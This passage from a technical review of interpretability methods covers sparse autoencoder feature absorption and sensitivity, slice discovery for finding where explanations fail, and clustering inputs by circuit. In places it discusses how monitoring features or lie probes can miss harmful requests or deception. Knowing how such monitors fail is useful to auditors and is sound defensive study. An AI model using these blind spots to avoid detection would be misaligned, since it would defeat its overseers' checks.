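Their absorption score starts with a probe trained to recognise the first letter. For each token, let *M* be the amount of the probe's direction that the main "starts with S" features supply, and *A* the amount that absorbing features supply. If the main features supply less of the direction than the model's own activations contain, and others make up for it, the token's score is

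*A* / (*A* + *M*)

Otherwise, the score is zero. The overall score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. If the feature in the illustration is completely absorbed on the 5% it misses and unaffected elsewhere, its score is 0.05. (Karvonen and colleagues publish 1 minus the score, so their charts would show 0.95.)

Like average faithfulness, this average needs to be broken down by input, because a score of 0.05 could also mean that every token lost a twentieth of its signal, which might not matter.

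Chanin and colleagues used a stricter measure, which counts a token as absorption only if the main features don't fire at all and one other feature clearly takes their place. They think this measure underestimates absorption, but they still found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features.

Both measures need a concept with reliable labels. First letters are ideal because anyone can check them, but harmfulness is harder to label. An auditor who has labelled examples of harmful requests could still train a probe on them and read the requests that the probe detects but the feature misses.

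General quality scores are no substitute for testing a feature across the inputs its description covers. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, note that 5% of features can behave incorrectly while the reconstruction score is 0.99, if the other features compensate. They studied pruning, which removes some of a model's weights so that it needs less compute to run. Features that worked on the original model can fail on the pruned one without any obvious sign, much as probes can fail after retraining.

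### Firing on similar texts

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that needs neither labels nor a description. Feature sensitivity is the share of inputs resembling a feature's activating examples on which the feature does activate. They measure it in four steps:

1. Collect 15 short passages on which the feature fires, ten of them the strongest cases.
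2. Give these to a language model and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and its SAE.
4. Calculate the share of the new texts on which the feature fires.

Most features did well on the test in an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. But a good interpretability score did not guarantee a good result. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth.

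With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 low scores may be due to chance. A feature that really fires on 80% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or less, so the 23 scores in that range are much stronger evidence.

Tian and colleagues also tested whether the new texts were poor imitations. They showed human judges a feature's activating passages next to one more text, without revealing where it came from. The judges rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 real activating passages. They rated only one of the generated texts "unrelated". Poor imitations therefore probably don't explain most of the misses, although the sample was small and at least one of the judges was an author. The feature may still depend on some detail that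 people don't notice, in which case it works consistently but people would describe it incorrectly.

Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. Smaller experiments with seven SAE designs showed the same trend. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability scores generally rise with dictionary size, so choosing an SAE by that score alone could lead to features that miss more of the inputs their descriptions cover.

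### What the sensitivity test leaves out

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from the largest SAE and kept the 2,061 that passed two filters. The first removed features with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, or about one per 130,000 tokens. The second removed features that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages to about 20 tokens.

Both filters make the test more reliable, but they may remove the features that matter most for a safety check. A feature for requests about nerve agents would rarely fire on ordinary web text, and a feature for a lie that becomes clear only over a long conversation might not fire on a short extract. The published averages therefore don't show how well such features work. Tian and colleagues suggest extending the test to rarer features and longer passages. An auditor interested in one feature could also look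 for examples in a specialised collection, such as a set of known harmful requests.

The test can also miss small gaps in a feature's coverage. Suppose a feature fails to fire on an arbitrary 5% of the inputs its description covers, and the ten generated texts are a random sample of all the inputs the description covers. The chance that the feature fires on all ten and gets a perfect score is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%.

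A high sensitivity score also doesn't confirm the description. If all the activating examples of the "harmful requests" feature concern weapons, the language model will write more requests about weapons. The feature may fire on all of them and still miss every request about fraud. To test the description, the auditor has to list the kinds of input that its wording covers and calculate the firing rate for each.

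The two tests together show whether the problem is in the description or the feature. If the feature fires on 95% of new weapon requests but only 5% of fraud requests, the description is too broad, and "requests about weapons" would be more accurate. If the feature fires on only half of the new weapon requests, narrowing the description to weapons won't help, because the feature itself is unreliable.

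### Descriptions that depend on the dataset

A description can also be wrong because all the examples came from one dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, before SAEs became common, by studying single neurons (individual numbers in a layer's output) in the language model BERT. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described events and began with a date. On a collection of novels, the examples in the paper show someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

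The researchers annotated 25 neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, so neuron 221 was not unusual. They also tested random directions in the space of activations, which nobody would expect to stand for anything. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 82% of the random directions and 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen groups of sentences. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron or direction has one meaning.

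The researchers attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction in another dataset are of a different kind. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

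SAE features can still fail when the dataset changes, even though each was supposed to have a single meaning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that show whether a question can be answered. They selected features using SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, and tested those features on four other datasets. An unanswerable question in these datasets might involve an equation with an unknown variable or the age of a person who isn't famous.

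On SQuAD, the best features reached about 0.8 accuracy, compared with about 0.9 for a linear probe. In the later of the two layers studied, several features did well on the equations, and a few did fairly well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. The features did badly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Someone who had tested only SQuAD and the equations might have concluded that the model has a general "unanswerable question" feature.

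In the earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found other features that worked well on BoolQ, the equations and the celebrity questions, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. This problem differs from absorption because the SAE contained useful features, but the standard selection method picked the wrong ones. Combining several of the selected features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets. The study covers one concept in one family of models, so other concepts may transfer better. It still suggests that an auditor should search for features separately in each important subgroup, not just test the feature that did best on the main dataset.

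### Repairs and their costs

The best-known fix for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls because its dictionary nests small groups of features inside larger ones. Training requires each group to reproduce the activations using only its own features. If "starts with S" is in the smallest group and "short" is not, the "short" feature can't supply the first letter for that group, so the "starts with S" feature has to fire on "short" as well.

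*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the Matryoshka design cut the absorption score on first letters in Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05 with the same number of active features, but the SAE reproduced two percentage points less of the variation in the model's activations. Training also takes more computation, because the SAE has to reconstruct the activations once for each group.

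*Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that the small inner groups also have a different, less visible fault called hedging, in which a feature mixes in parts of other concepts that tend to occur with its own. Hedging and absorption distort features in opposite directions, so giving the groups different weights in training can partly cancel them out. This weighting improved several test scores, but the researchers don't expect it to remove both faults completely.

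A Matryoshka SAE may also drop specific features sooner. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for the case where a general feature such as "fruit" replaces the features for apple, banana and pear. Suppose an input contains *k* specific concepts, and each differs from the general one by a part of size *α*. If the penalty per active feature is *λ*, using *k* specific features costs *λk*. Using only the general feature costs *λ* plus a reconstruction error of *α*²*k*. The general feature is cheaper once *λ* reaches

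*α*²*k* / (*k* − 1)

With two concepts, this threshold is 2*α*². Zhang and colleagues predict that it falls to *α*² in a Matryoshka SAE if the smallest group contains the general feature, and their simulations confirmed a downward shift. If real SAEs behave the same way, a design that makes a "chemistry" feature fire on the chemistry inputs it used to miss could also make a separate "nerve agents" feature less likely to fire, and a good first-letter score would not reveal this.

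Absorption can also weaken a feature without silencing it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found both forms in SAEs for image models. In the "soft" form, the general feature fires less strongly as the specific one fires more strongly, so a monitoring system that ignores activations below some cut-off could miss the general feature. One of their checks measures how often a "tennis" feature is active among images where a "tennis racket" feature is active. The auditor needs to know which features belong together but doesn't need labelled images.

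Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity also falls as dictionary size grows in Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption is only one cause of missed inputs, so fixing it won't necessarily eliminate them all.

Jin and colleagues instead change the penalty. The usual penalty is calculated separately for each input, so it falls when another feature takes over the "starts with S" direction on "short". Their method, C²R, adds a penalty calculated over a whole batch of inputs, which rises when one concept is spread over two features with similar directions. They report less absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. Their mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held in 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs of absorbing features they checked.

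The guarantee also allows some soft absorption. In the analysis of two features, the new penalty discourages absorption only above a certain level, which depends on how strongly the general concept appears on its own compared with the distinctive part of the specific one. At the median measured ratio, this level is about a tenth of the general feature's activation. Protection is weakest when the general concept seldom appears without the specific one, because the level is higher.

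Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, address the related problem that SAEs trained on the same model often end up with different features. They trained a Matryoshka SAE seven times, each time keeping the features that contributed most to the model's predictions and restarting the rest from scratch. This left a core of 197 features out of about 65,000, and new SAEs built around the core did better on several of Karvonen and colleagues' tests. Besides requiring repeated training, the method has a drawback for safety work because it can exclude rare features. It ranks features by a high percentile of their contribution over a sample of tokens, such as the 99th. At that setting, a feature active on fewer than 1% of the tokens scores zero.

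## Searching an explanation's errors for unnamed subgroups

The tests so far all require someone to list what to check, whether prompt variants, kinds of lie or kinds of input that a feature's description covers. Slice discovery automatically searches for coherent subgroups on which a model does badly, without needing such a list. Researchers developed it to study models' own errors, mostly on images, but with a small change an auditor can apply the same methods to an explanation's errors.

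### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the problem formally. The search starts with a trained model and a set of inputs with correct labels. Let ℓ be the score on one input, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A subgroup *S* is bad if

E[ℓ | in *S*] < E[ℓ | not in *S*] − *ε*

where E is an average and *ε* is the smallest gap that matters to the auditor. The search returns one or more functions *ψ*, each of which takes an input and its label and outputs 1 if the input belongs to a suspected subgroup. It succeeds if every bad subgroup *S* has at least one *ψ* for which

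P(in *S* | *ψ* = 1) > *β*

Suppose *β* is 0.8, and 200 films in a collection show an untreated collapsed lung. A function that picks out 20 films, 17 of them from this subgroup, counts as a success even though it misses the other 183. Those 20 films may be enough for someone to recognise the pattern, but they don't show how large the subgroup is.

The subgroups must also be coherent, meaning their members share a property an expert would recognise. Without this condition the problem is trivial, because the set of all the model's mistakes has an error rate of 100%. The formulas compare the output with a given list of coherent subgroups rather than measuring coherence, and such a list exists only in experiments where researchers planted the subgroups themselves.

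*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) adds that the search needs data the model was not trained on, because a network usually fits its training data too well to make informative mistakes on it. For the same reason, an auditor should search for a circuit's errors on prompts that were not used to find the circuit.

### K-means on the X-ray films

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered only the films that showed the condition, representing each film by the activations just before the X-ray model's output. They used k-means, which divides points into *k* clusters so that each point is nearest to the centre of its own cluster. For each *k* from 2 to 5, they took the two clusters whose error rates differed most, ignoring any with 100 films or fewer. Of the four resulting pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart.

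For collapsed lungs, 17% of the films in the high-error cluster showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, a difference that anyone looking through both would probably notice. On the limb X-rays, the two clusters looked much the same, with metal implants in 29% and 26% of the films and degenerative joint disease in 12% and 8%. Degenerative disease is far more common among the abnormal films as a whole, so most of the films showing it were presumably in clusters that the procedure did not return.

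K-means forms the clusters without using the errors, which are used only afterwards to choose between clusters. If a high-error subgroup is small, its members can end up inside a large cluster of similar inputs that the model handles well.

### Domino's mixture model

Domino uses the errors while it forms the groups. It first converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together. For photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions to give a picture and text that describes it similar embeddings.

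Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups and gives each input a probability of belonging to each one. It chooses the groups that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*Sⱼ*) · P(*zᵢ* | *Sⱼ*) · P(*yᵢ* | *Sⱼ*)^γ · P(*ŷᵢ* | *Sⱼ*)^γ

The outer sum covers the inputs and the inner one the groups.

- P(*Sⱼ*) is group *j*'s share of the data.
- P(*zᵢ* | *Sⱼ*) is high if the input's embedding *zᵢ* lies near the group's centre. Domino assumes that each group has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around its centre.
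- P(*yᵢ* | *Sⱼ*) is the frequency of the input's correct label in the group.
- P(*ŷᵢ* | *Sⱼ*) is the frequency of the model's answer in the group.
- The exponent *γ* sets the weight of the labels and answers relative to the embedding.

If *γ* is zero, this is ordinary clustering by similarity. As *γ* grows, the groups become more uniform in their type of error, such as classifying healthy patients as sick, but less uniform in content.

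To describe a group in words, Domino averages the embeddings of the group's members and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the best match. The subtraction stops Domino from describing a group of misclassified birds as "bird".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with planted subgroups, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made a subgroup rare, gave it wrong labels, or correlated the class with an irrelevant cue. Domino recovered 36% of the planted subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top-ranked description was the subgroup's name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of subgroup.

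So Domino missed nearly two thirds of the subgroups known to exist. On the subgroups with an irrelevant cue, a much simpler method, sorting the inputs by correct and predicted label, beat its mixture model. This is plausible, because if a model relies on sky to detect birds, most of its false alarms will be pictures of sky without birds. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give people a false sense of security.

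### Asking an annotator

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses a human annotator to guide the search. The method trains a classifier on a few inputs that the annotator has marked as inside or outside a subgroup. The annotator then labels the inputs on which the classifier is least certain, and the process repeats until the annotator has labeled a fixed number of inputs.

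They tested this on online comments, which they represented by activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Subgroups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. Subgroups defined by readers' reactions, such as "sad" or "disagree", were harder. For "disagree", the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels, or 2%. Other successful set-ups needed up to about 10% of the labels.

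Accuracy is a weak measure here. If a subgroup holds 15% of the comments, a classifier that always answers "no" is 85% accurate but finds none of them. The reported figures are also the best each set-up reached on the test data at any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic. The annotator has to recognise the subgroup to answer, so the method is mainly a low-effort way to follow up a suspicion. An auditor who has read a circuit's ten worst prompts and suspects that it fails in romantic contexts could use the method to find the rest of those prompts.

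### Starting from concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "water background" or "medium size", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. If the class is wrong, the error must come from the predicted concepts or from the step from concepts to class.

CB-SLICE switches each concept on and off to find which ones most affect the output on misclassified inputs. It clusters those inputs by their scores on these concepts, favoring clusters whose members share both the true and the predicted concepts. It then names each cluster after the concepts that would most affect an input's cluster assignment if changed.

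Konforti and colleagues compared it with other methods on four sets of images with known bad subgroups. "Top ten" in the table is the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the known subgroup, and "whole" is the share of all its members that do:

| Images | K-means, top ten | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole | CB-SLICE, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
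| Celebrity faces | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or out | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Pairs of digits to add | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The top ten members of Domino's groups make the groups look much purer than they are, so an auditor should also read members chosen at random. The comparison favours CB-SLICE because CB-SLICE groups only misclassified inputs, many of which come from the known subgroups anyway, and because its concept list included the properties that defined those subgroups, such as the background behind the bird. *HiBug2* (2025), which scores a model on combinations of named attributes, also depends on a list. Both methods can find combinations that nobody thought to test, as long as the properties involved are on the list.

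CB-SLICE found failures that nobody had planted. In one group of digit images it found, the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6.

### Whether people can use the output

A group of inputs becomes a finding only when someone can say what its members have in common and that description holds for new inputs. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in photographs. The students saw 20 photographs from each group and wrote down where they thought the model did badly. The groups came from Domino, from another method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's mistakes.

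The researchers then gathered new photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these was more than 20 points lower than on photographs of the same object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
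| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted the photographs well were no more likely to be correct: those that matched at least 15 of the 20 were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the failures within a larger set of similar photographs, most of which the model may handle well. For example, a group could consist entirely of snowy scenes even though snow doesn't make the model more likely to fail.

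People also interpret the same group differently. Three students described each group, and all three agreed on only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, including broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions.

Johnson and colleagues propose showing people counterexamples, inputs that fit the description but that the model gets right. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a tool for diagnosing language models' mistakes, similarly retrieves successes close to the failures in a group. An auditor of a circuit could use prompts on which the circuit matches the model as counterexamples.

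### From the model's errors to the explanation's errors

To search for an explanation's errors, an auditor replaces "the model was wrong" with "the explanation disagreed with the model". In Domino's formula, *y* then stands for what the model does and *ŷ* for what the explanation predicts:

| Explanation | In place of *y* | In place of *ŷ* |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | The full model's answer | The circuit's answer |
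| Probe for lies | Whether the model is lying | Whether the probe reports a lie |
| Feature description | Whether the feature fires | Whether the description fits the input |

For probes and features, both columns contain yes or no, so the formula works unchanged and separates misses from false alarms. A circuit may have thousands of possible answers, and two disagreements will rarely involve the same pair of words. For circuits, it seems better to replace the last two factors with one, P(*eᵢ* | *Sⱼ*)^γ, where *eᵢ* is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. This change is a proposal, as is using Domino on any kind of explanation.

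Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured this kind of disagreement and showed how much the replacement matters. Under mean ablation, the published John-and-Mary circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956. It chose the same name as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. On a separate set of 26,000 prompts, the model made 225 mistakes. At those rates, the circuit would disagree with the model on about 190 of the mistakes and about 130 of the correct answers. Ordinary slice discovery, which looks for the model's mistakes, would count those 130 as successes and miss any pattern in them.

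The following made-up example shows a search on a circuit's disagreements. A circuit is supposed to explain how a model keeps track of objects in boxes. In 50 of 1,000 test prompts, someone moves an object to another box halfway through, and the circuit disagrees with the model on 40 of these. It also disagrees on 19 of the other 950 prompts, so it matches the model on 94.1% of prompts overall. The auditor clusters the prompts twice, once with a text embedding that mostly reflects the setting and once with the model's activations:

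| Embedding | Cluster | Prompts | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Kitchens | 250 | 15 | 6.0% |
| Text | Offices | 250 | 14 | 5.6% |
| Text | Gardens | 250 | 16 | 6.4% |
| Text | Garages | 250 | 14 | 5.6% |
| Activations | A | 500 | 13 | 2.6% |
| Activations | B | 452 | 11 | 2.4% |
| Activations | C | 48 | 35 | 72.9% |

The text embedding spreads the 50 prompts evenly across the settings, so every cluster looks fine. Cluster C contains most of them, and the auditor can see that objects keep moving just by reading it.

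The mixture model can also pull a stray disagreement into cluster C. Suppose the circuit disagrees on a prompt whose embedding is ten times as likely under A as under C. Ignoring B, the prompt's probability of belonging to C is about 1% based on embedding and cluster size alone (*γ* = 0), 21% with *γ* = 1, and 88% with *γ* = 2. This helps if the prompt does involve a moved object. But if *γ* is too high, C will collect every disagreement regardless of content, and its high disagreement rate will be uninformative. The auditor should therefore write down what defines the cluster and measure the disagreement rate on new prompts that fit the definition.

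### Tests on explanations so far

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. Its explanations are short accounts of the steps a model takes. Li and colleagues copy the activation that supposedly holds the result of one step from a run on one prompt into a run on another, then check whether the answer changes as the account predicts. This gives a score for each pair of prompts. They link two prompts if the swap works in both directions, then search for a large set of prompts in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

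In one task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The account being tested was that the model works out the position of the relevant statement and retrieves the answer from there. Only 24% of pairs had a link. The search found a well-explained set, mainly questions about the first three statements or the last one, while the account failed on the six in between. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by plotting the scores by position, so the result shows that the method can recover a known subgroup without being given position information.

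Li and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether a new prompt belongs to the well-explained set. Swaps worked 90% of the time on prompts chosen by a rule based on position and 98% of the time on prompts chosen by a classifier that used SAE features, so position alone doesn't seem to determine which prompts are well explained.

Another experiment tested the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that supposedly holds the language spoken in a city, by swapping it between cities. The swaps gave the predicted answer only 14.3% of the time overall, but about 98% of the time when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Li and colleagues conclude that the account fails across languages. The high scores within a language are weaker evidence than they seem, because the account predicts that those swaps change nothing, and an activation with no information about language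 would pass the same test. An auditor who finds a well-explained subgroup should check that the explanation could have failed there.

A discovered subgroup can also help correct an explanation. Li and colleagues trained a small model to compute "(A and B) or C" and tested the explanation that one activation held the final answer. This explanation scored about 0.78. "A and B" was false for nearly all the inputs it explained well, and in those cases the final answer is the same as C. The activation held only C, and repeating the search on "A and B" recovered the remaining steps.

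In an earlier paper, *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) assigned different inputs to different simple explanations and left some inputs unexplained. They found that requiring higher faithfulness meant explaining fewer inputs. A report on an explanation that covers only part of the data should therefore give both its faithfulness and the share of inputs it explains.

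Li and colleagues first discard every input that the model gets wrong, to keep failures of the explanation separate from failures of the model. Their search therefore can't find the subgroup on which the John-and-Mary circuit did worst, because it consists of such inputs. Missing this subgroup matters in practice because the circuit can be improved on it. When Zhang, Geng and colleagues restored some of the attention heads that the circuit leaves out, at selected positions in the prompt, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes instead of 14.2%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

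Such a subgroup is easy to misdescribe. Models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied. On a set of science questions, one circuit for a Llama model matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its mistakes. But it matched only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close to a tie as the mistakes. The circuit therefore did poorly on near-ties, whether or not the model was right. In the John-and-Mary task, the gap between correct answers and mistakes remained even when the answers compared were equally close to a tie.

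For features, existing work covers only part of the problem. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes texts on which a feature fires strongly, sorts them into five clusters by k-means, and has a language model describe each cluster. One neuron in GPT-2 XL that an earlier study had labelled as possibly having a single meaning responded to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, among other things. This method finds inputs that a narrow description leaves out, but it can't find the fraud requests on which a "harmful requests" feature fails to fire, because it only uses texts on which the feature fires strongly. The descriptions also vary in quality, with an average AUROC of 0.65 for separating texts that fit the description from other texts, compared with 0.52 for descriptions taken from other features.

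*DECODE* has people label a few features by what went wrong, such as the description missing the context, and trains classifiers to extend those labels to the rest of a 16,384-feature dictionary. Because it groups features rather than inputs, it can point an auditor to a suspicious feature but not to the inputs on which that feature fails. Searching for the inputs a feature misses, with the description's predictions as *ŷ*, and searching a deception probe's misses are still only proposals.

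### Choosing the embedding

A clustering method can find a subgroup only if the embedding separates it from other inputs, as the text clusters in the boxes example show. The choice of embedding therefore matters at least as much as the choice of clustering method.

Eyuboglu and colleagues compared embeddings while keeping the rest of Domino fixed. They measured the share of a group's top ten members that came from the planted subgroup. On photographs, this share was nearly 15 percentage points lower with the activations of the classifier under study than with general-purpose embeddings. The difference was much smaller when the model relied on an irrelevant cue, presumably because a model that uses a cue has to represent it. This fits the k-means results on the X-rays, which also used the model's own activations. K-means separated the films by chest drain, a cue the model seems to have used,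 but not by degenerative joint disease.

For language models, a text embedding is likely to separate law from medicine but may place "Paris is in France" very close to "Paris is not in France". The model's activations may separate those two sentences well, but this depends on the layer, as the results on truth probes showed. If a probe fails because the layer it reads doesn't distinguish two kinds of lie, clustering activations from that layer won't distinguish them either. Activations from another layer, or a text embedding of the whole conversation, might distinguish them.

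*ProbeLLM* builds its embeddings from the question, the model's answer and the verdict on that answer, so that failures of the same kind lie closer together. An auditor studying a circuit could add the circuit's answer to the embeddings. The drawback, as with a high *γ*, is that the groups may then reflect the outcome more than anything a reader could recognise in the inputs.

Trying several embeddings is a sensible precaution, although each extra search produces more candidate subgroups on which the explanation does badly by chance. At least one embedding should reflect how the model processed the input as well as the input's content. Activations reflect the processing only indirectly, because they are the results of a computation and don't show which components contributed to the answer.

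## Grouping inputs by the computation the model uses

An auditor can group inputs by how the model processed them instead of searching an explanation's errors. For each input, the auditor computes an attribution pattern, a list of scores measuring how much each component or connection contributed to the output, and then groups inputs with similar patterns. Because the method doesn't rely on errors, it can separate two mechanisms even when a single pooled circuit scores well on both.

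Suppose half the inputs depend on connections A and B, and the other half on C and D. A circuit found on the pooled data can contain all four connections, as the mixing experiments showed, but individual inputs still show two distinct patterns of dependence. Grouping the inputs by these patterns before searching for circuits keeps the two mechanisms separate.

### From attribution patterns to separate circuits

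Rai and colleagues turned this idea into a method called DCD-Cluster (DCD stands for data-driven circuit discovery). It works as follows:

1. Score every connection on every prompt. Rai and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which compares the prompt with a counterfactual version that has a different answer. It multiplies the change in what a connection carries by the answer's sensitivity to that connection, averaged over several points between the two prompts. The result approximates the effect of ablating the connection, without a separate run for each one.
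2. Keep the connections that make up 99% of the total attribution, ignoring signs. Mark these 1 and the rest 0. If the scores are 6, −3, 0.95 and 0.05, their sizes add up to 10 and the largest three reach 99.5%, so the pattern becomes 1, 1, 1, 0.
3. Reduce each pattern to 20 numbers. GPT-2 small has on the order of 10,000 connections and Llama-3.1-8B about a million. Principal component analysis replaces this long list with the prompt's position along the 20 directions in which the patterns vary most.
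4. Sort the prompts into groups with k-means.
5. Find one circuit for each group with an ordinary circuit search.

Marking connections as 1 or 0 discards information. A connection responsible for 60% of the attribution counts the same as one responsible for 1%, and a connection that favours the right answer counts the same as one that opposes it. Rai and colleagues report similar results without converting connections to 1 or 0, so the lost information probably mattered little for their tasks.

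### Results against random splits

Circuits found on different parts of a dataset will differ somewhat however the dataset is divided, so Rai and colleagues compared their groups with random groups of the same number and sizes. They built mixtures of about 1,000 prompts and used 60% to form the groups and find the circuits, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The method had no information about which task or variant each prompt came from.

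When the mixture contained different tasks, every group held prompts from only one task. There were seven groups in GPT-2 small, seven in Qwen2.5-7B and eleven in Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for repeated lists scored well on repeated lists and close to zero on almost all John-and-Mary prompts, while the John-and-Mary circuits did the reverse. The random splits gave circuits that worked on both tasks, as pooled circuits had done in the earlier mixing experiments. A text embedding could probably also separate lists of names from sentences about a shop.

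Variants of a single task are a harder test. Rai and colleagues first looked at the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed on each other's prompts. DCD-Cluster put the two variants in different groups in all seven. For John-and-Mary variants, 100% of the prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, and for entity binding 87–99% did, compared with 50% under random assignment.

The circuits gave weaker evidence. In four of the seven pairs, they formed a clear two-block pattern, with different circuits working on different variants. A fifth pair showed a weaker, lopsided version. Random splits produced a boundary in two of the seven. With so few pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the make-up of the groups is the better reason to trust the method here. On the other 129 pairs, the circuits showed no consistent advantage over random splits.

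The model may use the same computation for some of the variants that grouping fails to separate. In Qwen2.5-7B, each group contained equal numbers of prompts that listed boxes with commas and prompts that used full stops. The circuit found on the comma prompts scored 1.07 on the full-stop prompts. The circuit found on the full-stop prompts scored only 0.53 on the comma prompts, but it scored just 0.45 on the full-stop prompts themselves, so its failure to transfer is little evidence that punctuation changes the mechanism.

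### One circuit for each prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a complete circuit for each prompt before grouping the prompts. Its method, ACC++, starts with the components that contribute directly to the answer. For each attention head among them, it finds what made the head attend to a particular word by removing contributions from earlier components, starting with the most influential, until the head's attention to that word falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become part of the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads they came from. Each contribution, called a signal, consists of a connection and a direction in activation space.

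They traced 3,000 John-and-Mary prompts, with 15 wordings and both name orders, and kept those that the model answered correctly. The distance between two circuits is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct signals that appear in both. If each circuit has 150 signals and they share 100, there are 200 distinct signals, so the distance is 1 − 100/200, or 0.5.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into one cluster for prompts that name the recipient first and one for prompts that name the giver first. Wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by wording and showed little sign of a split by name order. Gemma-2 2B had no sharp split of either kind. An auditor therefore can't assume that subgroups found in one model will exist in another, even on identical prompts.

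The traces also suggest how the two clusters in GPT-2 small differ. Both use an attention head that copies the recipient's name to the output, but the head receives different signals in each. When the giver comes first, four earlier heads mark the recipient as the second item in a pair. When the recipient comes first, that cue would pick out the giver, and the head instead receives more general cues about parallel sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call such interpretations suggestive. By their statistical test, 63% of the signals they examined in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted better than chance, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

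DCD-Cluster also grouped GPT-2 small's prompts roughly by name order, so two quite different methods produced similar groups. But the split doesn't necessarily mean that the model needs two circuits. In Rai and colleagues' tests, the circuit found on giver-first prompts scored 0.55 on recipient-first prompts, close to the 0.59 scored by the circuit found on recipient-first prompts. The recipient-first circuit scored only 0.52 on giver-first prompts, compared with 0.85 for the giver-first circuit. The giver-first circuit may contain most of what the model needs for both kinds of prompt.

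### Several mechanisms on one input

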